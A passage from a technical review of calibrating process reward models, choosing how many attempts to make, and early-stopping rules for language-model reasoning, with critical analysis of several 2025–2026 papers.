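The retraining improved ECE on AIME even though it used only MATH problems. However, a low ECE is easier to achieve on AIME because success is rare. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of the problems in a single attempt, so a predictor that returned zero for every bare question would have an ECE of 0.004, the same as the retrained model's figure over all prefixes.

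Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that gives every bin the same weight, so a few badly wrong high forecasts count as much as many correct low ones. By that measure, the error on AIME after retraining is still 0.13 for both R1-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH500, the error rose slightly after retraining for two of the six policies. All these figures pool prefixes of every length, so they don't show at which lengths the forecasts are reliable.

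A calibrated forecast has to match observed frequencies, so it should estimate the mean of V rather than the median. If 60% of the prefixes that look alike have V = 0.9 and the rest have V = 0.1, the median is 0.9 but only 58% of the traces will succeed. Minimizing squared error or log loss gives an estimate of the mean.

### How many attempts to make

Park and colleagues wanted the quantiles for deciding how many attempts a question needs, using the formula given earlier. To get at least one success with probability C, the chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, can be at most 1 − C, which gives

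$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For C = 0.99:

| True probability p | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 459 |

If the predictor returns 0.9 and the true probability is 0.1, the system makes two attempts when it needs 44 to have a 99% chance of a correct answer. Two attempts give it only a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²). The opposite mistake leads to 42 unnecessary attempts but almost guarantees a correct answer. When missing a correct answer is worse than wasting computation, it makes sense to use a low quantile instead of the mean.

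Suppose that 80% of the prefixes a predictor can't distinguish have V = 0.9 and 20% have V = 0.1. Their mean is 0.74, which calls for four attempts. Four attempts are plenty for the first group but succeed only 34% of the time in the second, so the overall success rate is 87%. The 10% quantile is 0.1, which calls for 44 attempts. That meets the target in both groups but is far more attempts than the first group needs.

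Using only eight rollouts makes the quantiles even more cautious. If every prefix in a group has V = 0.5, the observed rates vary by chance, and their 10% quantile is 2/8. An operator who used 0.25 would make 17 attempts instead of seven. Running more rollouts per prefix would reduce the number of unnecessary attempts, but sampling more prefixes would not.

In the main experiment, the PRM's output for the question alone determined the number of attempts, up to 64, using C = 0.99 and the 10% quantile. The original PRM then selected one of the finished solutions. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of the 64 attempts used.

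| Policy and problems | One attempt | All 64 | Adaptive, original PRM | Adaptive, retrained PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (2%) | 46.2% (64%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (2%) | 83.7% (23%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (2%) | 85.7% (31%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (2%) | 18.0% (96%) |

Calibration clearly matters, since using the original scores removed almost all the benefit of repeated attempts. On MATH500, the retrained PRM preserved most of that benefit with 23% to 64% of the compute, and allocated about four times as many attempts to the hardest problems as to the easiest. But giving every question fewer than 64 attempts would also achieve some of this saving, so the fairer comparison is with a fixed number of attempts per question that uses the same average compute.

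On AIME the method saved almost no attempts, because it makes the maximum number when the forecast is low. The drop from 26.7% to 18.0% is too large to come from making 4% fewer attempts. Chance probably explains much of the gap, because the 26.7% is exactly 16 of 60 problems and appears to come from one selection per problem, while the 18.0% averages 100 trials.

Park and colleagues also used forecasts partway through the reasoning, in a search that normally keeps eight partial traces and tries eight continuations of each. In one version, the forecasts determine how many continuations to try. With this version, R1-Qwen-7B used 37% of the usual computation on MATH500, and its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.4%. On AIME, it used 45%, and accuracy rose from 13.3% to 31.7%. These are single runs, and the AIME gain is 11 problems. It would be surprising if less search really improved accuracy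 this much, although having fewer candidates gives an unreliable PRM fewer chances to pick a bad continuation.

With no limit on attempts, the system is also guaranteed in theory to find a correct answer with probability at least C(1 − β̃), where β̃ is the quantile level adjusted for error on a validation set. For C = 0.99 and β̃ = 0.1, this lower bound is 89%. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the validation set and the selector always identifies a correct solution. AIME problems do not meet the first condition.

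### When the labels come from another policy

A PRM's rollout labels often come from a different policy than the one it later scores. In October 2026, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separated the error this causes from the PRM's own. If π₁ is the policy that produced the labels, π₂ the policy in use, and r the PRM's forecast at a prefix s, then

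$$r(s)-V^{\pi_2}(s)=\left[r(s)-V^{\pi_1}(s)\right]+\left[V^{\pi_1}(s)-V^{\pi_2}(s)\right].$$

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) returns 0.9 for a prefix from which the labelling policy succeeds 70% of the time and the policy in use succeeds 30% of the time. The total error is 0.6, of which 0.2 is the PRM's error in estimating the labelling policy's success rate and 0.4 is the gap between the policies. More labels from the labelling policy can reduce the 0.2 but not the 0.4. The two parts can also cancel when they have opposite signs, so a forecast may happen to be accurate for one policy and be badly wrong for the next.

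Qiao and colleagues looked for both parts in a PRM built on InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model, and trained on VisualPRM400K-v1.1. Its errors centred on zero for held-out problems from a source in the training data, but were much larger on a geometry collection left out of training. Its forecasts were too high on average when a weaker 2-billion-parameter policy supplied the rollouts instead, especially on MathVision, an unfamiliar benchmark. The MathVision result mixes both parts, because the problems and the policy were both new.

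Their method, BayesianPRM, replaces the single forecast with a weighted average of several. It works as follows:

1. Train several output layers, or heads, on one shared language model. A different fixed random network added to each head keeps them from becoming identical.
2. On held-out data, compute how probable each head's forecast makes the observed number of successful rollouts, and train a small network to give more weight to the heads that explain the counts better. New prefixes have no counts, so this network has to predict the weights from the model's hidden state and the heads' forecasts.
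3. Multiply each head's weight by exp(−r/β₂), where r is its forecast and β₂ is a constant, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. This favours lower forecasts, and a smaller β₂ favours them more strongly.

For example, suppose three heads return 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a prefix with 12 successes in 16 rollouts. Under these forecasts, the probabilities of that count are 0.051, 0.101 and 0.0002. With equal starting weights, the heads' new weights are therefore 34%, 66% and 0.2%, and the weighted average forecast is 0.70. With β₂ = 0.5, the last step lowers it to 0.66.

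This last step addresses overestimation, but it uses no information about the current policy. The reduction depends on β₂ and on how much the heads disagree. If they all return 0.9, the forecast stays at 0.9 however weak the policy is. If the policy is stronger than the one used to generate the labels, lowering the forecast can make it less accurate. Park and colleagues address the policy gap more directly by collecting rollouts from each policy, though this requires far more computation for each new policy.

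To test BayesianPRM, Qiao and colleagues took 1,000 prefixes from each of four visual benchmarks, ran 16 rollouts per prefix with InternVL3-8B, and had another language model judge the answers. They compared BayesianPRM with a standard PRM and with BetaPRM, the model from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that also estimates its own reliability. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks. The overestimation column is a Brier score that counts only forecasts above the rollout success rate, and the last column gives accuracy when the PRM picks one of 16 solutions.

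| Model | Brier score | Overestimation | ECE | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM picks better solutions than the standard PRM but is slightly less calibrated, so its extra output for reliability did not make its probabilities more accurate here. BayesianPRM does best on all four measures, but its ECE of 0.186 is still large, and overestimation accounts for about 85% of its squared error. Its advantage in picking solutions is modest, since a majority vote scores 54.3% and a single attempt 51.8%.

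Removing the reliability weights lowered best-of-16 accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the four benchmarks, and removing the preference for lower forecasts lowered it by 0.6 to 1.1. Removing either also worsened calibration on MathVision. The main test doesn't measure the policy gap separately, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing each part of the error.

### Estimating the whole distribution

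Quantile regression estimates each quantile separately, so a model can return a 30% quantile lower than its 20% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, May 2026) proposes a method that prevents this using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. For distributions over a single number, the optimal map preserves order, and the quantile function is such a map. Ma and colleagues train a network whose structure guarantees that order, using the PRM's hidden state as an input. An operator can then request any quantile without retraining.

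The full distribution also allows a better choice of N than a single quantile does. Ma and colleagues average the chance of at least one success over the distribution and choose the smallest N for which this average reaches C. In the earlier example, where 80% of prefixes have V = 0.9 and 20% have V = 0.1, this gives 29 attempts, compared with four using the mean and 44 using the 10% quantile.

For R1-Qwen-7B, scored by the same Qwen PRM that Park and colleagues used, the method reduced the ECE from 0.19 to 0.03 on MATH500 and from 0.77 to 0.42 on AIME. The MATH500 figure includes problems from the training data. In the same paper, a version of quantile regression that adds one linear layer to the PRM's hidden states achieved 0.09 and 0.43. Park and colleagues report 0.07 on AIME after calibration, but their uncalibrated error was also lower, at 0.51 rather than 0.77, for the same PRM, policy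 and problems. The two papers must therefore have measured the error differently, so their results can't be used to tell which method is better.

Ma and colleagues warn that their method depends on how well the original PRM ranks prefixes. With a weaker PRM, ReasonEval, the method worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

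## Deciding when to stop, continue or start again

An operator may stop a trace because the model can already answer or because the attempt is likely to fail. Papers on early stopping often merge these decisions, although they depend on different quantities. In the first case, the operator forces an answer and keeps it, so the decision depends on whether that answer would be right about as often as one given after more reasoning. In the second, the operator discards the attempt and either tries again or gives up, and the choice depends on V and how much compute the alternatives would take. At the end of the running example, the model is confident of 31 but V is close to zero, so a rule that waits only for confidence would stop there and return the wrong answer.

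### When a poor attempt is worth finishing

Suppose a program can check answers, the model can try again as often as needed, and every token costs the same. A fresh attempt takes c₀ tokens on average and succeeds with probability p₀, so solving the problem from scratch takes c₀/p₀ tokens on average. The current attempt needs c more tokens on average and succeeds with probability V. Finishing it, and starting again only if it fails, takes c + (1 − V)c₀/p₀ tokens. This is the cheaper plan when

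$$\frac{V}{c}>\frac{p_0}{c_0},$$

that is, when the current attempt offers more expected successes per token than a fresh one. The tokens already spent don't matter.

If a fresh attempt takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, it yields 0.06 successes per thousand tokens, and solving the problem from scratch takes 16,667 tokens on average.

| V | Tokens left | Successes per thousand tokens | Expected total if finished first | Cheaper plan |
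|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 0.08 | 15,833 | Finish |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.04 | 17,500 | Start again |
| 0.2 | 7,500 | 0.027 | 20,833 | Start again |

A prefix with V = 0.2 is worth finishing when 2,500 tokens are left, because the break-even value, p₀c/c₀, is then 0.15. The break-even value is 0.45 with 7,500 tokens left and 0.03 with 500. A single threshold on V for the whole trace will therefore be too low early on or too high near the end.

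The rule needs p₀ for this particular problem, and a failing attempt is evidence that the problem is hard. If p₀ is 0.05, a fresh attempt yields only 0.005 successes per thousand tokens, and finishing the current attempt at V = 0.1 yields eight times as many. If a predictor detects only how hard the problem is, its forecast stays at p₀, so a restart is never justified while fewer than c₀ tokens remain. Restarting is worthwhile only if the predictor can distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same problem, and most predictors are weakest at this.

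Deciding whether to continue also requires estimating how many tokens are left, and failing traces tend to run long. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, 2026) found that correct traces from Qwen3-4B on AIME problems averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Suppose a trace has V = 0.2 after 10,000 tokens, and will end at 12,000 if it succeeds and 25,000 if it fails. The expected remainder is 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 15,000 = 12,400 tokens, so finishing yields only 0.016 expected successes per thousand tokens.

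The formula also ignores later chances to stop. An operator can continue for another 1,000 tokens and then reassess, which makes continuing more attractive than the formula implies, but can also abandon new attempts early, which makes restarting more attractive. If nobody can check the answers, a restart may just add another wrong candidate. If only one attempt is possible, abandoning it only saves tokens, so the operator has to decide how many tokens a correct answer is worth. If it is worth 100,000, an attempt with 2,500 tokens left is worth finishing whenever V is above 0.025.

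### Detecting attempts that are failing

A search guided by a process reward model usually scores each candidate step only after it is complete. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, instead score each candidate after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and let the language model finish only the highest-scoring quarter.

The correlation between the partial scores and the score at the end of the step was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. But both scores come from the same PRM, so this shows that its scores are stable, not that they are correct. The steps may also be short. Cheshmi and colleagues model the correlation as √(τ/L) after τ of a step's L tokens. By that formula, a correlation of 0.78 after 32 tokens implies a step of only about 53 tokens.

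The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The numbers in brackets show how many times less computation early rejection used than the ordinary search.

| Model and number of candidates | Ordinary search | Reject after 32 tokens | After 64 | After 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 46.2% | 39.6% (3.0×) | 42.0% (3.4×) | 45.5% (8.4×) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 51.4% | 47.2% (1.1×) | 51.2% (1.1×) | 51.3% (1.5×) |
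| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 51.7% | 45.9% (5.8×) | 53.9% (6.7×) | 55.2% (8.7×) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 58.8% | 55.6% (1.5×) | 59.3% (2.0×) | 66.1% (2.7×) |

According to the abstract, computation falls by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of performance. That roughly holds here for rejection after 128 tokens, but rejection after 32 lowered scores by 3 to 7 points in every row, and on another test, SAT-MATH, Llama lost up to 8 points even with the 128-token version. The largest reductions in computation come from the smallest searches. Computation also falls as rejection comes later, which is odd because the model then writes more of each rejected step. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute this to the surviving steps being better.

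Early rejection, like value-guided search, needs only a ranking of the candidates. It always discards three quarters of them, however good they are, and it can't detect when the whole search should start again.

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) looked for signs of failure in how a model revises its work. They used Qwen3-8B to generate 100 reasoning traces for each of 60 AIME problems, then had the same model, with reasoning turned off, score every line for how clearly it retracts or redoes earlier work. They grouped backtracks that start within 500 words of each other into bursts.

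On AIME 2024, incorrect traces averaged 4.8 bursts of two or more backtracks, and correct ones averaged 1.9. But the median incorrect trace was also 2.6 times as long, so the number of bursts per word was about the same. The difference was clearer in the last twentieth of the trace, where 21–25% of lines in incorrect traces were backtracks, compared with 4–5% in correct ones. The last twentieth can't be identified until the trace is finished, so the proposed policy uses only features of the prefix, such as the rate of backtracks, the size of the largest burst and the position of the first severe backtrack. A logistic regression fitted to other problems converts these features into a probability of failure.

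The table shows the accuracy of the traces that each rule keeps on AIME 2024, where accuracy without filtering is 73.2%.

| Words | Keep traces that finish within this length | Burst policy | Rate of backtracks only | Discarded by burst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 21.7% |
| 5,000 | 45.7% | 68.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% | 73.9% | 76.0% | 42.7% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 26.8% |

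Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi emphasise the burst policy's large advantage over a length limit at 2,000 and 5,000 words. However, a limit of 2,000 words discards 99.8% of traces, so almost any rule would beat it. The limit's score of 10.0% is exactly 3 of 30 problems, which suggests that a problem with no surviving trace counts as zero. An operator who can try again would make more attempts at such a problem rather than record a wrong answer. Compared with no filtering, the burst policy gains 0.3 points at 2,000 words and loses 5 at 5,000. The rate of backtracks alone does as well or better at 5,000 and 8,000 words, so there is little reason to measure bursts. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to score several hundred lines per trace.

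**CoDE-Stop.** The method that Hosseini and colleagues propose has a separate condition for each decision. Whenever the model writes "Wait", CoDE-Stop forces an answer and records its confidence c, the average probability of the answer's tokens. It stops because the answer is ready when c reaches a threshold that rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first two checks. It stops because the attempt is failing when a degeneration score reaches a second threshold, τ. At check k, the score is

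$$D_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1+\log\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right)v_i,$$

where T is the number of tokens written by each check, and v is 1 if 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55 and 0 otherwise. The quantity 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is where confidence would be at the next check if it kept changing at the same rate. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 projects to 0.4 and counts against the trace, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 projects to 0.8 and doesn't. Early trouble weighs more. When the trace reaches 16,000 tokens, a bad check at 2,000 tokens has a weight of 3.1.

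In one trace with a very high score, the model wrote "let me check if there" 239 times before reaching the 32,768-token limit.

The fairest comparison is with DEER, an earlier method that also forces answers and stops when confidence passes a fixed threshold, but has no condition for failing attempts. The figures are averages over four benchmarks, and the token counts include the forced answers.

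| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4%, 8,344 tokens | 77.4%, 6,294 | 76.9%, 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3%, 7,532 | 79.6%, 4,684 | 78.1%, 4,287 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0%, 7,514 | 64.2%, 6,292 | 63.3%, 5,848 |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2%, 5,729 | 72.0%, 4,830 | 71.3%, 4,622 |

CoDE-Stop uses 4–8% fewer tokens than DEER but is 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate, so its balance between accuracy and token use is not clearly better.

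The degeneration score rises partly because the trace gets longer. If a fixed share q of checks are bad, the score after k checks is about 2qk. When Hosseini and colleagues normalised the weights to remove this growth, the savings almost disappeared. They also tested DEER with a fixed limit of 40 checks, which saved tokens on incorrect traces. CoDE-Stop saved more at the same accuracy, but its threshold was scaled to each benchmark's usual number of checks, which ranged from 2.5 to 14.4 for Qwen3-4B. A length limit scaled in the same way would be a stronger baseline.

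CoDE-Stop returns the forced answer from a failing attempt instead of starting a new one. These results therefore can't show how many more problems an operator would solve by using the saved tokens for new attempts.

### Harmful overthinking

The case for stopping once a model has an answer is strongest if more reasoning can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line of a trace and found the first prefix that gave the correct one. They call any further reasoning harmful overthinking if the model ends with a wrong answer, and verbose if the answer stays right. Qwen3 answered 55.8% of GPQA questions correctly with its full reasoning, and would have reached 77.9% by stopping at the first correct prefix. On AIME 2025, the same change would have raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%.

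These gains can't be achieved in practice, because finding the first correct prefix requires knowing the correct answer. Lucky guesses also inflate them. A model that guesses independently among four options at eight prefixes will be right at least once 90% of the time. Guessing does not explain the AIME result well, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Harmful overthinking was also more common on free-form questions, where a lucky guess is less likely, than on multiple-choice ones.

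Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping once the forced answer had stayed the same for five lines, a rule that needs no answer key. This halved the length of the traces, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The rise in harmful overthinking is doubtful, because accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of traces with at least one correct prefix. That share went from 76.6% to 82.7%, and cutting traces short can't add correct prefixes. The two sets of figures probably come from different traces or different scoring.

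A change in the kind of reasoning can also signal that a model is ready to stop, and it takes less computation to detect. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) classifies each step as it appears and tracks the balance between steps that build an answer, such as restating the problem, and steps that evaluate one, such as verification. Stopping when the balance shifted to evaluation saved 20–50% of tokens at similar accuracy on five standard benchmarks, but harder problems needed a more cautious threshold. The shift doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a model can also verify a wrong one.

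### An audit of ten stopping methods

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods under the same conditions. They classify methods by the evidence used to decide:

- **Hidden states.** A trained classifier reads the model's activations, which adds no text but may not transfer to a new model.
- **Provisional answers.** The method forces complete answers and checks whether they agree, which is expensive when an answer is long.
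- **Other outputs.** The method uses token probabilities, entropy or a short question about whether the reasoning is sufficient.

The test replays stored reasoning, so it excludes methods that alter the reasoning itself. The model writes one full trace per question, and every method reads that same trace from the beginning without seeing what comes later. When a method stops, the model writes a final answer from the part read so far. Replay gives the same decisions as live use would on that trace, and removes chance differences between separate runs. The token count includes every forced answer and check, but assumes that the model can reuse its stored computation without extra work.

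The audit's measure, target-integrated token efficiency (TITE), compares a method with an oracle that knows the right answers and picks, for each question, the smallest of several token budgets that gives a correct one. TITE multiplies two fractions. The first is the share of the accuracy gap between no reasoning and the oracle that the method closes. The second is the oracle's token count divided by the method's, capped at 1. If accuracy is 40% without reasoning and 90% for the oracle, a method that scores 80% with twice the oracle's tokens gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A method that scores 65% with the same number of tokens as the oracle gets 0.5. An operator who cares about accuracy might well prefer the first method, so TITE is best read beside the accuracy figures.

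The next table gives accuracy on mathematics and science.

| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Oracle | DEER | PUMA | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% | 59.0% | 70.1% | 57.3% | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.1% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% | 80.2% | 86.5% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
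| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7% | 74.9% | 85.8% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 50.4% |

CoDE-Stop lost 2 to 5 points in its own paper, but 22 to 27 points on four of these five models. Nguyen and colleagues used the default settings for methods that need no training, while Hosseini and colleagues had tuned the threshold τ for each model on the same small validation set, with values ranging from 3.3 to 35. A badly set threshold may therefore explain much of the loss, but an operator who installs the method without tuning it would have the same problem.

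Accounting for the computation used in checking changes which method looks best. With GPT-OSS-20B, PUMA, which uses provisional answers, is more accurate than DEER but has a TITE of 0.278 against DEER's 0.381. Checking can even use more tokens than it saves. In experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, the Think or Not method shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning from 8,344 tokens to 6,595, but its checks brought the total to 11,668.

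No method did best everywhere. The highest TITE for each model ranged from 0.207 to 0.406 on mathematics and science, but stayed below 0.15 on programming problems for every model except Gemma. A program usually opens with imports and function names, so a short forced answer provides little information. On tests of factual accuracy, DEER scored 46.5% with Qwen3.5-4B, below the 52.4% the model scored without reasoning. Trained methods didn't always transfer well. TERMINATOR, a module that Nguyen and colleagues retrained on mathematics problems, scored 28.6% on mathematics and science with R1-Qwen3-8B, about the same as the model scored without reasoning. Combining methods by vote didn't consistently beat the best single one.

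**Correct answers that later go wrong.** Nguyen and colleagues took traces where one method had stopped at a correct answer and checked the answers that other methods got by stopping later. With GPT-OSS-20B, 0.8% of the later answers were wrong on AIME 2026 and 13.3% on GPQA Diamond. The highest rate in any setting was 20.6%. To avoid relying only on points chosen by the stopping methods, the researchers also stopped traces at random positions and sampled eight answers at each. They fitted the best curve in which accuracy never falls, and simulated how much accuracy would appear to fall by chance. The average drop from an earlier stop to a later one was 1.2 percentage points larger than expected by chance, and 3.6 points larger in the worst setting.

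More reasoning helps on average, but it can do harm. That harm is much smaller than the gains from stopping at the first correct prefix suggest. For most methods, most failures came from stopping too early.

A model forced to stop reasoning early may continue reasoning in its final answer. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers given after early stops for reasoning markers and words such as "wait" and "hmm". They found them in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers, about a fifth of Gemma's and almost none of GPT-OSS-20B's. Counting these words can misclassify ordinary prose as reasoning. But when a model does keep reasoning, the forced answer is partly a short rollout, so its accuracy overstates how ready the model was to answer when it was stopped.

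Stopping early may weaken the reasoning even when the answer is correct, which matters to anyone who intends to check both. A judging model rated the reasoning behind correct answers on a scale from 10 to 100. For most methods, early stopping lowered the rating by 4 to 17 points on programming and by 10 to 32 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

### Setting the threshold

The safest way to choose a threshold is to test it on complete, graded traces. Suppose 1,000 attempts average 10,000 tokens each and 600 succeed, which gives 0.06 successes per thousand tokens. A check at 4,000 tokens flags 300 attempts that, if continued, would use 9,000 more tokens each and produce 60 successes in total. That is only 0.022 successes per thousand additional tokens, so stopping them is right. It raises the overall rate to 0.074, with 540 successes from 7.3 million tokens. If the flagged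 attempts had only 1,000 tokens left each, continuing them would produce 0.2 successes per thousand tokens, and stopping them would be a mistake.

This calculation has to be made separately for each problem, or for groups of problems of similar difficulty, because a rule can improve the pooled rate just by giving up on the hard ones. Anyone who wants hard problems solved should compare the average number of tokens per solved problem, and include the computation used by the checks.

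To stop reasoning once the answer is ready, the operator first decides how much accuracy to give up, then picks the lowest confidence threshold that stays within that limit on validation problems. A small validation set can't confirm that the loss in accuracy is small. Even if stopping early turns none of 300 answers on different problems from right to wrong, the true rate of such errors could still be 1%.

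Thresholds need resetting for each model and kind of task. Hosseini and colleagues tuned their threshold, τ, on 40 problems. To adapt it to a new benchmark, they multiplied it by the average number of checks on that benchmark divided by the average on the old one. Compared with tuning on each benchmark, this scaling changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points. But it requires knowing the typical trace length for incoming questions, which is difficult when the questions are mixed.

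### How stopping changes the data

Attempts abandoned under a stopping rule never receive a final label. If the rule stops every attempt with a forecast below 0.15, nobody will learn whether those forecasts were too low. The remaining attempts have a higher success rate and a narrower range of forecasts, so the predictor's AUROC on them will usually fall even if the predictor hasn't changed. Restarts also change the data, because hard problems then contribute more attempts.

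Labelling abandoned traces as failures is worse than leaving them out. A prefix with V = 0.2 would get the label 0 every time the rule stopped it. A predictor retrained on those labels would give similar prefixes even lower forecasts, so the rule would stop more of them. V should describe what happens when the model continues without interruption.

The operator can estimate how often flagged traces would succeed by letting a random share of them finish. If 5% finish, each counts 20 times when the operator estimates calibration or retrains the predictor. Out of 1,000 flagged traces, 50 would run to the end, which takes 125,000 tokens if each has 2,500 left. If 10 of them succeed, the estimated success rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 6 points. That is too imprecise to establish whether the true rate is above a break-even value of 15%, so the operator would need to collect more of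 these traces, or let a larger share finish, before changing the threshold.

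## Failures that predictors miss

Forecasts tend to be too high on harder problems, stopping rules often fail on a new model, and critics can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. But a predictor can also miss failures on problems much like its training data. It matters which failures it misses, because the right response depends on the failure. Another attempt is the obvious remedy if the model can usually solve the problem, but it only wastes tokens if the model can't solve it at all.

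In October 2026, Subhnil and colleagues studied failed reasoning traces from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. For each trace, they used rollouts to find out whether the model could still have recovered and, if so, until what point.

### Three kinds of wrong trace

For each prefix of a wrong trace, the best reachable value is the highest continuation value at that prefix or any later one in the same trace:

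$$V^*_t=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}.$$

It can stay level or fall as the trace goes on, but it can't rise. A trace is unrecoverable from the first point at which this value is 0.1 or less, and the position of that point determines the kind of failure:

- In a capability gap, the trace is unrecoverable from the bare problem onwards.
- In a trace lost midway, which the paper calls a PIT, recovery is possible at first but not after a particular step, the failing step.
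- In a near miss, recovery is still possible at every prefix tested, although the trace ends in a wrong answer.

Applied to the running example, the definitions give:

| Prefix | Rollout rate | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 (sign error) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

This trace was lost midway, and its failing step is the last one, 25 + 6 = 31, even though that arithmetic is correct. The sign error caused most of the drop in V, but 3 of 16 rollouts still recovered from it. Sampling noise could easily change the result. If V at prefix 3 is exactly 3/16, there is a 17% chance that 16 new rollouts would give at most one success, which would make the sign error the failing step. Two successes at prefix 4 would make the trace a near miss.

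About 53% of the larger model's wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% were lost midway and 9% were near misses, compared with 56%, 39% and 5% for the smaller model.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut reasoning traces on AIME problems at words such as "wait" and had the model finish again from each cut. Some failures were recoverable, in that the original trace ended in a wrong answer but the most common answer among the continuations was right. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy by up to 13 points on AIME 2024, or four problems out of 30. The comparison was with a single attempt, so any vote over several answers might have produced some of this gain.

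### How a calibrated probe can miss most failures

Subhnil and colleagues' main probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states from two layers at each step. They trained it on copied final labels. At the last step, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier using eleven features of the text. Adding the probe's score to those features raised the classifier's AUROC by about 0.04, so the activations provide some extra information. The probe was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger.

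Yet it gave most wrong traces a forecast of at least 0.5, which the paper counts as a miss:

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost midway | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The calibration figure can look good despite these misses because wrong traces are a minority. Out of 1,000 traces from the larger model, about 827 are correct and 173 are wrong, and at these rates the probe misses about 134 of the wrong ones. If nearly all the correct traces also score above 0.5, about 961 traces score above 0.5 in total, and 86% of them are correct. Forecasts averaging 0.86 would match that group's accuracy, even though the group includes most of the wrong traces. Calibration also doesn't show which kinds of failure make up the other 14%.

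The high miss rates therefore depend partly on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.8 would catch more failures but also flag more correct traces. The difference between kinds of failure doesn't depend on the cutoff in the same way. For the larger model, the probe scored a randomly chosen trace that was lost midway above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time.

The probe misses lost traces more often (81.5%) than near misses (46.6%), but an exact forecaster of V would do the reverse. By the last prefix tested, a trace lost midway has a rollout rate of at most 0.1, while a near miss has a higher one. An exact forecaster would flag the lost trace, but it would rightly give a forecast above 0.5 to a near miss that still had a 60% chance of success. Most of the 81.5% is therefore due to errors in the probe, but some of the 46.6% is not. The probe may miss more lost traces because a lost trace has often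 settled on its wrong answer, which makes its ending look like that of a correct trace, while a near miss has not yet settled. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The study tested whether trace length, the position of the answer, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at the start could explain the gap between lost traces and near misses. After adjustment for all four, the gap was 12.5 percentage points for the larger model but only 3.7 for the smaller. The study had set a threshold of 8 points in advance, so the finding is well supported only for the larger model. When traces of the same problem were allowed in both the training and test data, the smaller model's gap was 8.5 points, which would have passed the threshold.

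### Why another probe gives the opposite order

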